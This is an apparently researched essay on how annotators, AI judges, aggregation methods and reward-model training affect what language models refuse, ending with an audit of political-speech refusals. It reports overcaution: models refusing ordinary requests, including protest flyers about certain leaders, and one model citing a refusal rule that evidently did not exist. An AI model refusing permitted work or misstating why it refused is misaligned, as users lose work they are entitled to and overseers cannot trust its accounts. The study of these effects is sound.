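The F1 score combines the two percentages, *a* and *b*, as 2ab / (a + b), which falls sharply if either is low. For the model with human safety ratings, this is 2 × 100 × 84.7 / 184.7 = 91.7. Rule-based rewards scored higher because they greatly reduced over-refusal, although they let through slightly more unsafe content.

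This doesn't prove that the annotators' morals made the human-rated model overcautious. The annotators had worked with similar prompts and instructions for months, and had detailed guidelines. An earlier version of the model refused everything, which the researchers attributed to a gap in their own instructions, but this version used the corrected data. The F1 score also gives equal weight to unsafe replies and needless refusals, so a company that cared much more about avoiding unsafe replies could reasonably prefer the human-rated model.

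The F1 score of 97.1 measures how well the model followed OpenAI's policy, which the researchers took as given. Members of the research team also decided which test requests should be answered. If the policy had classed drug doses as disallowed content, refusing the MDMA question would have raised the score. Rule-based rewards therefore shift influence from annotators to the people who write the policy, turn it into propositions and check the results.

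Designers also make other choices that affect refusals. Mu and colleagues found that changing the ratio between requests to refuse and requests to answer in the training data led to a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They also found that the choice of grading model had a large effect. The largest model they tried classified 93.6% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

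Even a detailed policy left some disagreement about how to classify requests. Human labellers agreed with an automated system on about 85% of the training and test requests it had marked as safe to answer. Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety ratings from people to models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases. They suggest measuring those biases and combining the method with human data.

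### AI raters disagree with one another

AI raters don't apply a common, neutral standard, so it matters which one a company uses. Oesterling and colleagues, who developed the Annotator Policy Models, found that pairs of AI raters gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances. They tested two OpenAI models and three from the Qwen family, and even models from the same family disagreed. The dataset had no detailed labelling guidelines, so better instructions might have reduced the disagreement.

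AI systems also differ widely in what they judge to be hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including general chat models and commercial content moderation tools, and concluded that the choice of system fundamentally determines what counts as hate speech.

Some of the 1.3 million test sentences used a slur in a positive statement, such as one calling members of the group "great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs as harmful even in these sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. People also disagree about whether a slur is harmful whatever the speaker means, or whether the meaning matters more. A company that picks one of these systems as its rater also takes a position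 on that question, perhaps without realising it.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Some of an AI rater's leanings come from the model it was built on. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the original model's values survive this training.

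Researchers gave ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In an earlier study of the same kind, a reward model based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

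To see whether the difference went beyond one pair of words, the researchers used two word lists that psychologists had compiled. One covers agency, or achieving one's own goals, and includes "success" and "capability". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, and includes "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models were responding to the words' meaning. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

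The original language models differed in the same way. For each possible one-word answer, the researchers compared the probability that Gemma would give it, *p*, with the probability that Llama would, *q*:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The score is high for words that Llama is more likely to use and low for words that Gemma is more likely to use. Multiplying by the average probability stops words that neither model would use from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

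Other explanations remained possible, because the developers of the ten reward models had used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preferences and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Further runs with different amounts of data needed roughly 100,000 preferences or more to largely overcome the gap.

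More preference data doesn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different original models. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after training on 100,000 preferences. Another team's pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that team's training method may have helped preserve the original models' leanings.

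This is good evidence that human ratings don't fully determine a reward model's values. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the researchers studied one-word answers to abstract questions. Gemma-based models also ranked words about care and purity higher, and people who put more weight on these concerns tend to find comments more offensive, but this doesn't show that a Gemma-based reward model would favour more refusals. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on the same safety ratings, one from each base, and comparing how they score refusals and answers to borderline requests.

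### GPT-4 and 112 human raters

An AI rater could still be a good substitute for people if its judgments matched theirs. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) tested this in *Annotation alignment*, using the 350 DICES conversations and ratings from 112 people. They had five models rate how unsafe each conversation was and compared the models' ratings with the share of people who had called it unsafe.

GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human verdict, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. The median person's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4 did better than about 81% of the individuals. But the average verdict of three randomly chosen people had a higher correlation, 0.72.

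When the researchers split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95. The human average was therefore very stable, so random variation among the raters can't explain most of GPT-4's departures from it. GPT-4's success also depended on its instructions. When it had to rate a conversation without first analysing it, its correlation with the human average fell to 0.47, below that of the median person.

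GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people considered unsafe. In 17 of these, a user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice, and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

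If a company had replaced these people with GPT-4, its chatbot might have become more willing to give advice and less tolerant of stereotypes. But some of that difference could come from the instructions, and Movva and colleagues didn't test how changing the definition of safety would affect GPT-4's ratings.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others. None of the ten combinations of race and gender differed clearly from the rest, but the data couldn't rule out important differences. For example, a random group of raters the same size as the group of Latina women could have had a correlation with GPT-4 anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64. Agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as among all the raters.

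GPT-4 was much worse at predicting disagreements between groups. The researchers showed it each conversation and asked which of two groups had rated it more unsafe. They compared White raters with Black, Asian and Latino raters in turn, and all three correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the real differences were close to zero. A company using GPT-4 to find conversations that divide Black and White raters, such as the one about the lynching tree, would probably have done about as well by guessing.

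All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a high correlation with the average rater wouldn't show that a newer model could predict these disagreements, since GPT-4 matched the average fairly well and still failed to predict them.

### How AI judges rate refusals

AI judges are good at recognising refusals. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), an expert and two AI judges classified 1,540 replies by whether they fulfilled the request. The expert's agreement with each AI judge, corrected for chance, exceeded 0.89.

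Agreement falls when the question is less clear-cut. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three AI judges to check translations and summaries. The judges' agreement was about 0.98 on whether a model had refused and 0.75 to 0.80 on whether it had added a warning. The study dropped a measure of whether models had toned down the content because the judges couldn't score it consistently.

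AI judges and chatbot users differ on whether a refusal was a good reply, which is a question of values. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared their ratings of ethical refusals, which cite harm or safety, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data. AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but there was no such difference for technical refusals.

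Pasch calls this a "moderation bias". The result for technical refusals suggests that AI judges rate refusals higher than people do only when the model gives a moral reason. A company that relied on AI judges to choose between replies could therefore train its model to refuse on ethical grounds more often than its users would like.

Users' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Someone who asks for a dangerous recipe will probably dislike a refusal, but the people the recipe might harm don't rate the reply. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), earlier studies found that users generally prefer refusals that explain the reason and offer alternatives, so some low ratings may reflect a badly worded refusal rather than a belief that the model should have complied.

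### Simulating demographic groups

Since a single AI rater can't represent everyone, some researchers ask models to imitate people from different groups. A prompt might tell the model to answer as a 60-year-old Black woman. If this worked, it would be much cheaper than hiring a diverse panel.

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests paired with demographic profiles and asked them to score each request from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). GPT-4o's scores changed little with the profile, which the researchers cite as evidence that the method is "demographically robust". But the method was meant to capture differences between groups, and a model that ignored the profiles entirely would have looked even more robust.

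The researchers didn't compare the scores with those of real people, and the available human evidence shows the opposite pattern for age. GPT-4o was stricter when given older profiles, with an average score of 0.36 for profiles aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 for profiles over 40. Among the human DICES raters, younger people called more replies unsafe. The comparison isn't exact, because the people judged replies and the models judged requests.

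The prompt was also ambiguous, because it told the model to evaluate a request "under the given demographic context", which could describe either the person judging the request or the person making it. A model might rate a question about alcohol as riskier when it comes from a teenager, without predicting that teenagers would judge such questions more strictly.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) summarises several studies of simulated groups, which had mixed or negative results. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts to simulate a group often fail for the groups they are meant to represent, and warns that they can exaggerate a group's identity.

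Whoever writes the prompt also has a lot of discretion. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) collected the prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they varied in how they assigned the model a role and how they indicated the person's demographic traits.

One alternative is to ask the model to describe a group's opinions instead of role-playing a member, for example by asking what share of Black women would call a reply unsafe. *From Fallback to Frontline* cites evidence that models are more accurate at this than at role-play. But they may still not be accurate enough. When Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about groups without role-play, it couldn't tell which group had objected more.

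*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that matching the average of all groups wouldn't be enough either. In the lynching-tree conversation, a model that predicted 53%, midway between the Black raters' 70% and the White raters' 36%, would be off by 17 percentage points for each group. The paper therefore proposes comparing an AI judge with the spread of ratings in each group.

That comparison requires ratings from real people. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* proposes using a limited number of these ratings to correct the AI's estimates for each group, and collecting more from the groups whose ratings the AI estimates least accurately. The paper acknowledges that these groups are often already marginalised and would have to do more of the rating work, and it recommends paying them fairly.

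## Does training on different people's ratings produce a different model?

Even if two groups rate answers differently, models trained on their ratings might not differ. Training could average out the differences or enlarge them. To find out, researchers have to train copies of one model on different people's ratings and keep everything else the same.

No published experiment appears to have trained copies of a model on different groups' ratings and then compared what they refuse. In the few experiments that came close, the copies did behave differently, but those experiments measured toxicity, political opinions, or refusals after a change in the AI labelling method.

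### How training can enlarge a small majority

Suppose annotators compare two replies to the MDMA question, one that gives a dose range and one that declines. A reward model usually turns such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean that raters should split evenly, and a wider gap means a larger majority. If 60% of raters prefer the refusal, its score must be higher than the other reply's by ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, treats each comparison as a draw from a target population of annotators. On this view, hiring different people can change the 60% figure.

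The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard objective, which the model should make as large as possible:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β is the penalty weight. With only two possible replies, the model that does best on this objective has

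odds of refusing = starting odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to refuse or answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of refusal become e^(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58 to 1. The model then refuses about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the raters preferred refusal.

The effect is strongest when raters are almost evenly split. With the same settings, the model would refuse 12% of the time if 45% of raters preferred refusal, and 88% of the time if 55% did. A small change in who rates the answers could therefore reverse the model's usual behaviour on a borderline request.

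In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result and report that penalty weights typically lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At a weight of 0.01, even a 55% majority makes refusal practically certain. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the model give the same reply every time. They call the loss of minority views "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

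*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the point beyond two replies. If a trait is more common among the highest-scoring replies than among all the model's replies, stronger training towards high scores makes the model show that trait more often. The paper is about flattery of the user's beliefs, but the same mathematics would apply to refusals.

The 98% figure depends on several assumptions, and real training will usually fall short of it:

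- The starting odds are even. If the starting model refused only 1% of the time, the same ratings would raise this to 37%, so leanings from pretraining can survive.
- Training continues until the model reaches the best possible result. Developers can stop earlier, and Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI has done so.
- The reward model has learned the exact split for this request. In practice it has to generalise from other requests, most of which only a few people rated.
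- The 60% reflects a real preference. The formula gives the same scores whether 60% of raters firmly favour refusal or every rater is unsure and picks it six times in ten.

Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that can keep the model's replies closer to the share of raters who prefer each one. At one setting, if 60% of raters preferred a refusal, the model would refuse 60% of the time. That may suit questions of opinion, but it works badly for refusals because users can ask again. Someone who asked three times would have a 78% chance of getting the dose at least once. Slocum and colleagues also note that much of the disagreement between raters may be random error, in which case training that follows the majority helps.

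Random errors tend to cancel out when many people rate the answers, but a bias most raters share does not. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions could create such a bias. If most annotators spend their days reading distressing material, the strain might change which answers they all reward. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no experiment.

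*BA-DPO* (2026) tests whether training passes on shared biases. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to ordinary RLHF. Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO adjusts the main model directly to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. The researchers planted biases in one set of ratings and used real annotators' biases about length and formatting in another. The trained model took up the bias in every setting and model they tested.

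That is good evidence that training can pass on what raters share. But a bias about length isn't a moral view. The researchers introduced the other biases themselves because they knew of no public dataset suited to testing real biases about gender or race.

### Models trained on women's and men's ratings

The most direct experiment with real people is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

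An "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety training, wrote the replies. For some, the researchers told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The raters therefore saw a wide range of replies, some of them vile.

The paper reports that men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. This is a difference in odds, not in average ratings. The regression tables in the extended version give an odds ratio of 0.821, calculated after the researchers reduced the five-point scale to "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply was toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. Similarly, Black participants' "44% higher" ratings for emotional awareness would mean a 59% chance of agreeing if White participants had a 50% chance. Liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly on toxicity.

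Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of a model on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Within each pair, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated this with seven models and combined the results:

- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
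- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'.

Emotional awareness was scored yes or no, so the last two gaps mean about five more emotionally aware replies per hundred. All three results were statistically significant. But training on a group's ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other. For example, training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings didn't detectably change emotional awareness. So a model trained on a group's toxicity ratings might not pick up that group's views about refusals.

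Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. DPO learns from which of two replies received the higher rating. If a group rated every reply one point higher, most of these comparisons would stay the same. The gaps between the models must come mainly from something other than higher ratings overall, such as the groups preferring different replies, or chance.

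Chance is hard to rule out because the groups were small and their members disagreed with each other. The study had 138 Black participants, so the models in that comparison could have learned from at most 690 ratings per group. Agreement beyond chance on toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and in the other groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A different sample of women might well have produced a somewhat different "women's model".

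Testing seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on one model, but not that it would hold for another sample of raters, because all seven learned from the same people. The missing comparison is between models trained on two random samples of women. If those also differed by about 0.035, the gap between the women's and men's models would be weak evidence that the raters' gender made a difference.

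The scoring is another weakness. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged all the replies. Two human experts checked 50 of them and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. Even an accurate judge has to use some standard of emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's may be closer to that of White liberals. Black participants might have found the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware than the other. The researchers could have tested this by asking members of both groups to rate both models.

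The experiment started with seven "abliterated" models, which had been modified to stop refusing requests. When such a model becomes less toxic, it may have started to decline nasty requests or to answer them more politely, and the toxicity score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How researchers combined the ratings

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they aggregated the ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the same models before training.

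| Method | What the model learned from | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating, separately | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating of each reply, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating of each reply | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only replies that everyone had rated the same | −0.039 |

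Keeping all the ratings instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Other technical choices also had larger effects than the raters' gender. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one made a difference of 0.044. When models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

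Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Earlier evidence suggests that a majority vote can erase a smaller group's objections, but the results of this experiment have simpler explanations.

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 replies, so requiring full consensus would have kept only about 260 replies, whereas keeping everything left 5,475 separate ratings. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus method leaves fewer examples. It may have done poorly only because 260 examples weren't enough.

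Averaging, majority vote and random selection make a fairer comparison, because each leaves one rating per reply. Averaging did best by a wide margin. Like a majority vote, it hides disagreement, since a reply that two people rated 1 and 5 gets the same score as one that both rated 3. It may have done better because it uses everyone's rating, which reduces random error.

Majority voting needs more raters than this study had. Each reply had about three, and some had only two. When two people disagree on a five-point scale, the vote is a tie and the computer picks one of their ratings at random. That probably explains why majority voting did little better than random selection. A company with 20 raters per answer might see a much smaller gap between voting and averaging.

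Studies of classifiers, which label text instead of writing replies, give further reason for caution. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared ways of training hate-speech classifiers on posts that had divided annotators. A classifier trained on "soft labels", which record how annotators split, such as two to one, scored 0.605 on borderline cases. One trained on majority votes scored 0.595, a difference that could be due to chance. A classifier that learned each annotator's decisions separately did worst on the disputed posts.

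*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, also found that methods that keep every rating had more effect on where a model agreed with its annotators than on how closely it agreed overall. Combining ratings into one label can therefore affect a model, but keeping every rating won't necessarily make it represent people better.

The choice between voting and averaging could make refusals more or less likely. In the earlier MDMA example, the refusal won the vote but the dose reply had the higher average. Averaging makes refusal less likely if a minority feels strongly that the model should answer, and more likely if the minority feels strongly that it should decline.

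### Democratic and Republican feedback

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used simulated raters to test a much sharper contrast. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from a group that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and another on feedback from a group with the reverse split. Both copies learned from the same questions and candidate answers. The simulated raters' preferences came from Pew Research Center surveys.

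The researchers then asked both copies of each model 160 new survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely. The two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 12% for a Mistral model. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model, and every time, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

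Some of these differences come from randomness in training. The main experiment couldn't measure how much, because no two copies were trained on the same mix of raters, but a side experiment with an even smaller Qwen model gives a rough idea. Two copies trained on separate feedback gave different answers on 31.9% of questions, compared with 3.8% when both received feedback from the whole population. Randomness therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences, although the researchers ran each version of this test just once.

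The simulated raters were also far more partisan than real ones. Each preferred the available answer most popular in their party, so Democrats never disagreed with each other. A company therefore can't use the measured gaps to estimate how much hiring more Republicans would change its model. Training strength also mattered a great deal. With a weaker setting, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions.

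Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from the training questions and then tested the copies on it. The Qwen copies still gave different answers to a third or more of the questions, and the differences still followed party lines. The pattern was less consistent in the other two models. If moral views carry over between subjects in the same way, raters who disapprove of drug use could change how a model answers questions about sex or gambling, even if they never saw those questions, but nobody has tested this for refusals.

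### Relabelling the same answers

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, did measure refusals, but they varied the labelling method instead of the people. They had a Llama model label 443 pairs of replies in two ways. In the first, the model recorded facts about each request and reply, such as the topic and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Eight handwritten rules then turned these facts into a verdict, such as "unjustified refusal". In the second, the same model read a short description of the rules and gave the verdict itself.

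The two methods produced opposite preferences in 93 of the 443 pairs, or 21%. Lyu and Rahmani trained five copies of Google's Gemma on each set of labels. They then tested the copies on 655 toxic requests and 1,319 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

| | Refused safe requests | Refused toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Trained on the rule-based labels | 40.5% | 85.0% |
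| Trained on the AI judge's labels | 45.6% | 84.8% |

Changing a fifth of the labels changed the over-refusal rate by about five percentage points and had no detectable effect on refusals of toxic requests. The difference in over-refusal was much larger than the variation between training runs. This is the best evidence so far that different ratings of the same answers can change what a model refuses. OpenAI's comparison of human safety ratings with rule-based rewards, described earlier, suggests the same, though it varied more than the labels.

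Five points is also far less than the change from 12% to 88% in the worked example. Gemma had little training data and was tested on requests it hadn't seen. The formula describes the result of complete training on one known request, so it overstates how much a few hundred comparisons will change a finished model.

The experiment covered only one model, and Lyu and Rahmani designed this comparison after seeing their main results. They also selected the pairs with an earlier version of the rule-based method, so the test doesn't show which method is better in general. They identified refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of each reply, which can miss polite evasions.

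Two groups of people would probably disagree about fewer pairs than these two methods did. In the study of AI-generated images, for example, small panels from some ethnic groups flagged about 6% of contentious images that other panels passed. The effect on refusals might be smaller than five points, unless the disagreements were mostly about the requests closest to the boundary between answering and refusing.

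Lyu and Rahmani also found that AI raters can leave gaps in the data by refusing to label some requests. In a separate check on 200 requests, the Llama model failed to label eight of the 22 that involved harmful content about self-harm, instead declining or offering emotional support. A company that discarded such cases would lose ratings on a subject where it most needs to decide how its model should respond.

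### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine Ali and colleagues' real raters with Lyu and Rahmani's measurement of refusals, and add the comparisons that both lack. It could work as follows:

1. Collect several hundred borderline requests, such as the MDMA question, along with some that are clearly safe and some that are clearly dangerous. For each, write one reply that helps and one that declines. Match their length and quality, so that raters don't choose between them on style.
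2. Recruit a large pool of raters and ask which of a separate set of borderline requests a model should refuse. Use their answers to divide them into a permissive group and a restrictive one.
3. Have everyone rate the same pairs with the same instructions, pay and working hours. If only one group spent months reading violent material, its ratings might reflect strain instead of values.
4. Train copies of one ordinary model, which already refuses some requests, on each group's ratings. Use the same number of comparisons each time, and repeat the training with several different samples of raters from each group.
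5. Train further copies on random halves of the whole pool. These show how much models differ when the raters' views don't.
6. Ask every copy new requests, 20 times each, and record how often it complies fully, complies partly or declines.

Suppose the permissive group's models refused 30% of the new borderline requests and the restrictive group's refused 42%. If models trained on random halves usually differed by about three points, the raters' views would probably account for most of the 12-point gap. If they often differed by 12 points, the gap would not be evidence that the raters' views mattered.

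Researchers could then divide the same raters by gender or age and train again. Demographic balance would be a poor way to control what the model refuses if the women's and men's models differed no more than the models trained on random halves, but the permissive and restrictive groups' models differed more. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with detailed rules instead of vague ones to see how much of the gap depends on annotators' discretion. Comparing ways of combining ratings would require at least ten raters per pair and the same number of comparisons for each method.

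The researchers would need to measure refusals carefully, because people don't always agree on what counts as one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the paper's researchers labelled the same replies and disagreed about roughly 11% of them. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, matched the human labels on 96.3% of the replies all three agreed on, while a search for set phrases was less reliable. If one group's models gave more half-answers than the other's, the choice of classifier alone could create or hide a gap of several percentage points in refusal rates. People who don't know which model wrote a reply should therefore check the disputed cases.

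University researchers can run this kind of experiment. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total and used open models of a size that university researchers regularly train. A result from a small open model might not hold for ChatGPT or Claude, which go through many more stages of training, and only their developers could repeat the experiment on those models.

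## Do the designers' views show in what released models refuse?

Outsiders can't run training experiments on ChatGPT or Claude, but they can send the same requests to released models and compare the refusals. These audits test models that people use. However, the models differ in their training data, rules, raters and filters, and any of these could explain why two companies' models refuse different requests.

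The audits have found that released models differ widely in what they refuse, even when they come from the same company. Few of these differences point clearly to the designers' moral views. Cases where a developer changed one rule or one stage of training are more informative, but they are few, and most lack good measurements.

### Protest flyers and limericks

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to an Associated Press story by Tang (2026), *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. The study included Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the Board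 says Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026 the researchers sent seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two were for text that justified violence or joked about it. The targets were leaders, offices, institutions and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent each request five times and collected 13,524 replies.

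The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They switched off the optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. They didn't test the companies' own apps, where a user might get a different answer.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups. For violent material, they refused 92% of requests about the restrictive places and 94% of those about the permissive ones.

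The Board's statistical analysis allows for differences between models, places and targets. It puts the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a plausible range from 2.75 to 27. The range is wide partly because the study covered only ten places. The Board gives both refusal rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
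|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

One Google model refused 30% of requests about restrictive places, and another refused none. Of Anthropic's two models, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 47.5% of requests about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 7.5%. If the designers' moral views determined these refusals, we would expect models from the same company to be more alike.

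The results for named leaders are more specific but rest on only five requests each. This table shows how many of the five flyers three models refused to write:

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
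| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for a response to the study, but none replied immediately.

### Why protect Thailand's king but not Britain's?

Anthropic's staff are unlikely to think the Saudi crown prince deserves more protection from criticism than King Charles does. Some models also gave opinions that conflict with their refusals. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave a yes-or-no answer about whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it advised against doing so, nearly always citing human rights. Yet it refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping or King Vajiralongkorn.

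One possible reason is concern for the user. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might be arrested. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The models' reasoning about whether to protest also fits. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

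The Board warns that models might refuse to help someone in Brisbane protest against China or Saudi Arabia. It didn't test this directly, because the requests never mentioned Australia. Researchers could add a sentence to the requests placing the protest in Brisbane. If refusals fell sharply, concern for the user's safety would be a likely cause of the original refusals, and many designers would endorse that moral consideration.

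Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwanese targets, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Safety can't explain the difference, because people in Taiwan can criticise the president freely. The model may have learned to associate Taiwan with political sensitivity because so much writing about the island concerns its dispute with China, but the audit can't confirm this.

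The models' explanations for their refusals don't settle whether the designers' views influenced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to write a flyer about Erdogan stated that it didn't make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Trump. The Board found no evidence that the rule existed, and it cautions that a model's stated reason is an unreliable guide to the cause.

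National law is another possible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in almost all of its reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings. All six companies tell their users not to break local laws. A model trained on such a policy might wrongly apply the law of the country under discussion to a user somewhere else. It could then refuse even if nobody at the company wanted to protect the king.

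DeepSeek is based in China, so the law is a more direct explanation of its models' answers than its designers' views are. Both of its models always advised against protesting against the Chinese authorities, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave favourable answers to all 60 opinion questions about China that it answered. A company subject to Chinese law has good reason to produce such models whatever its engineers believe.

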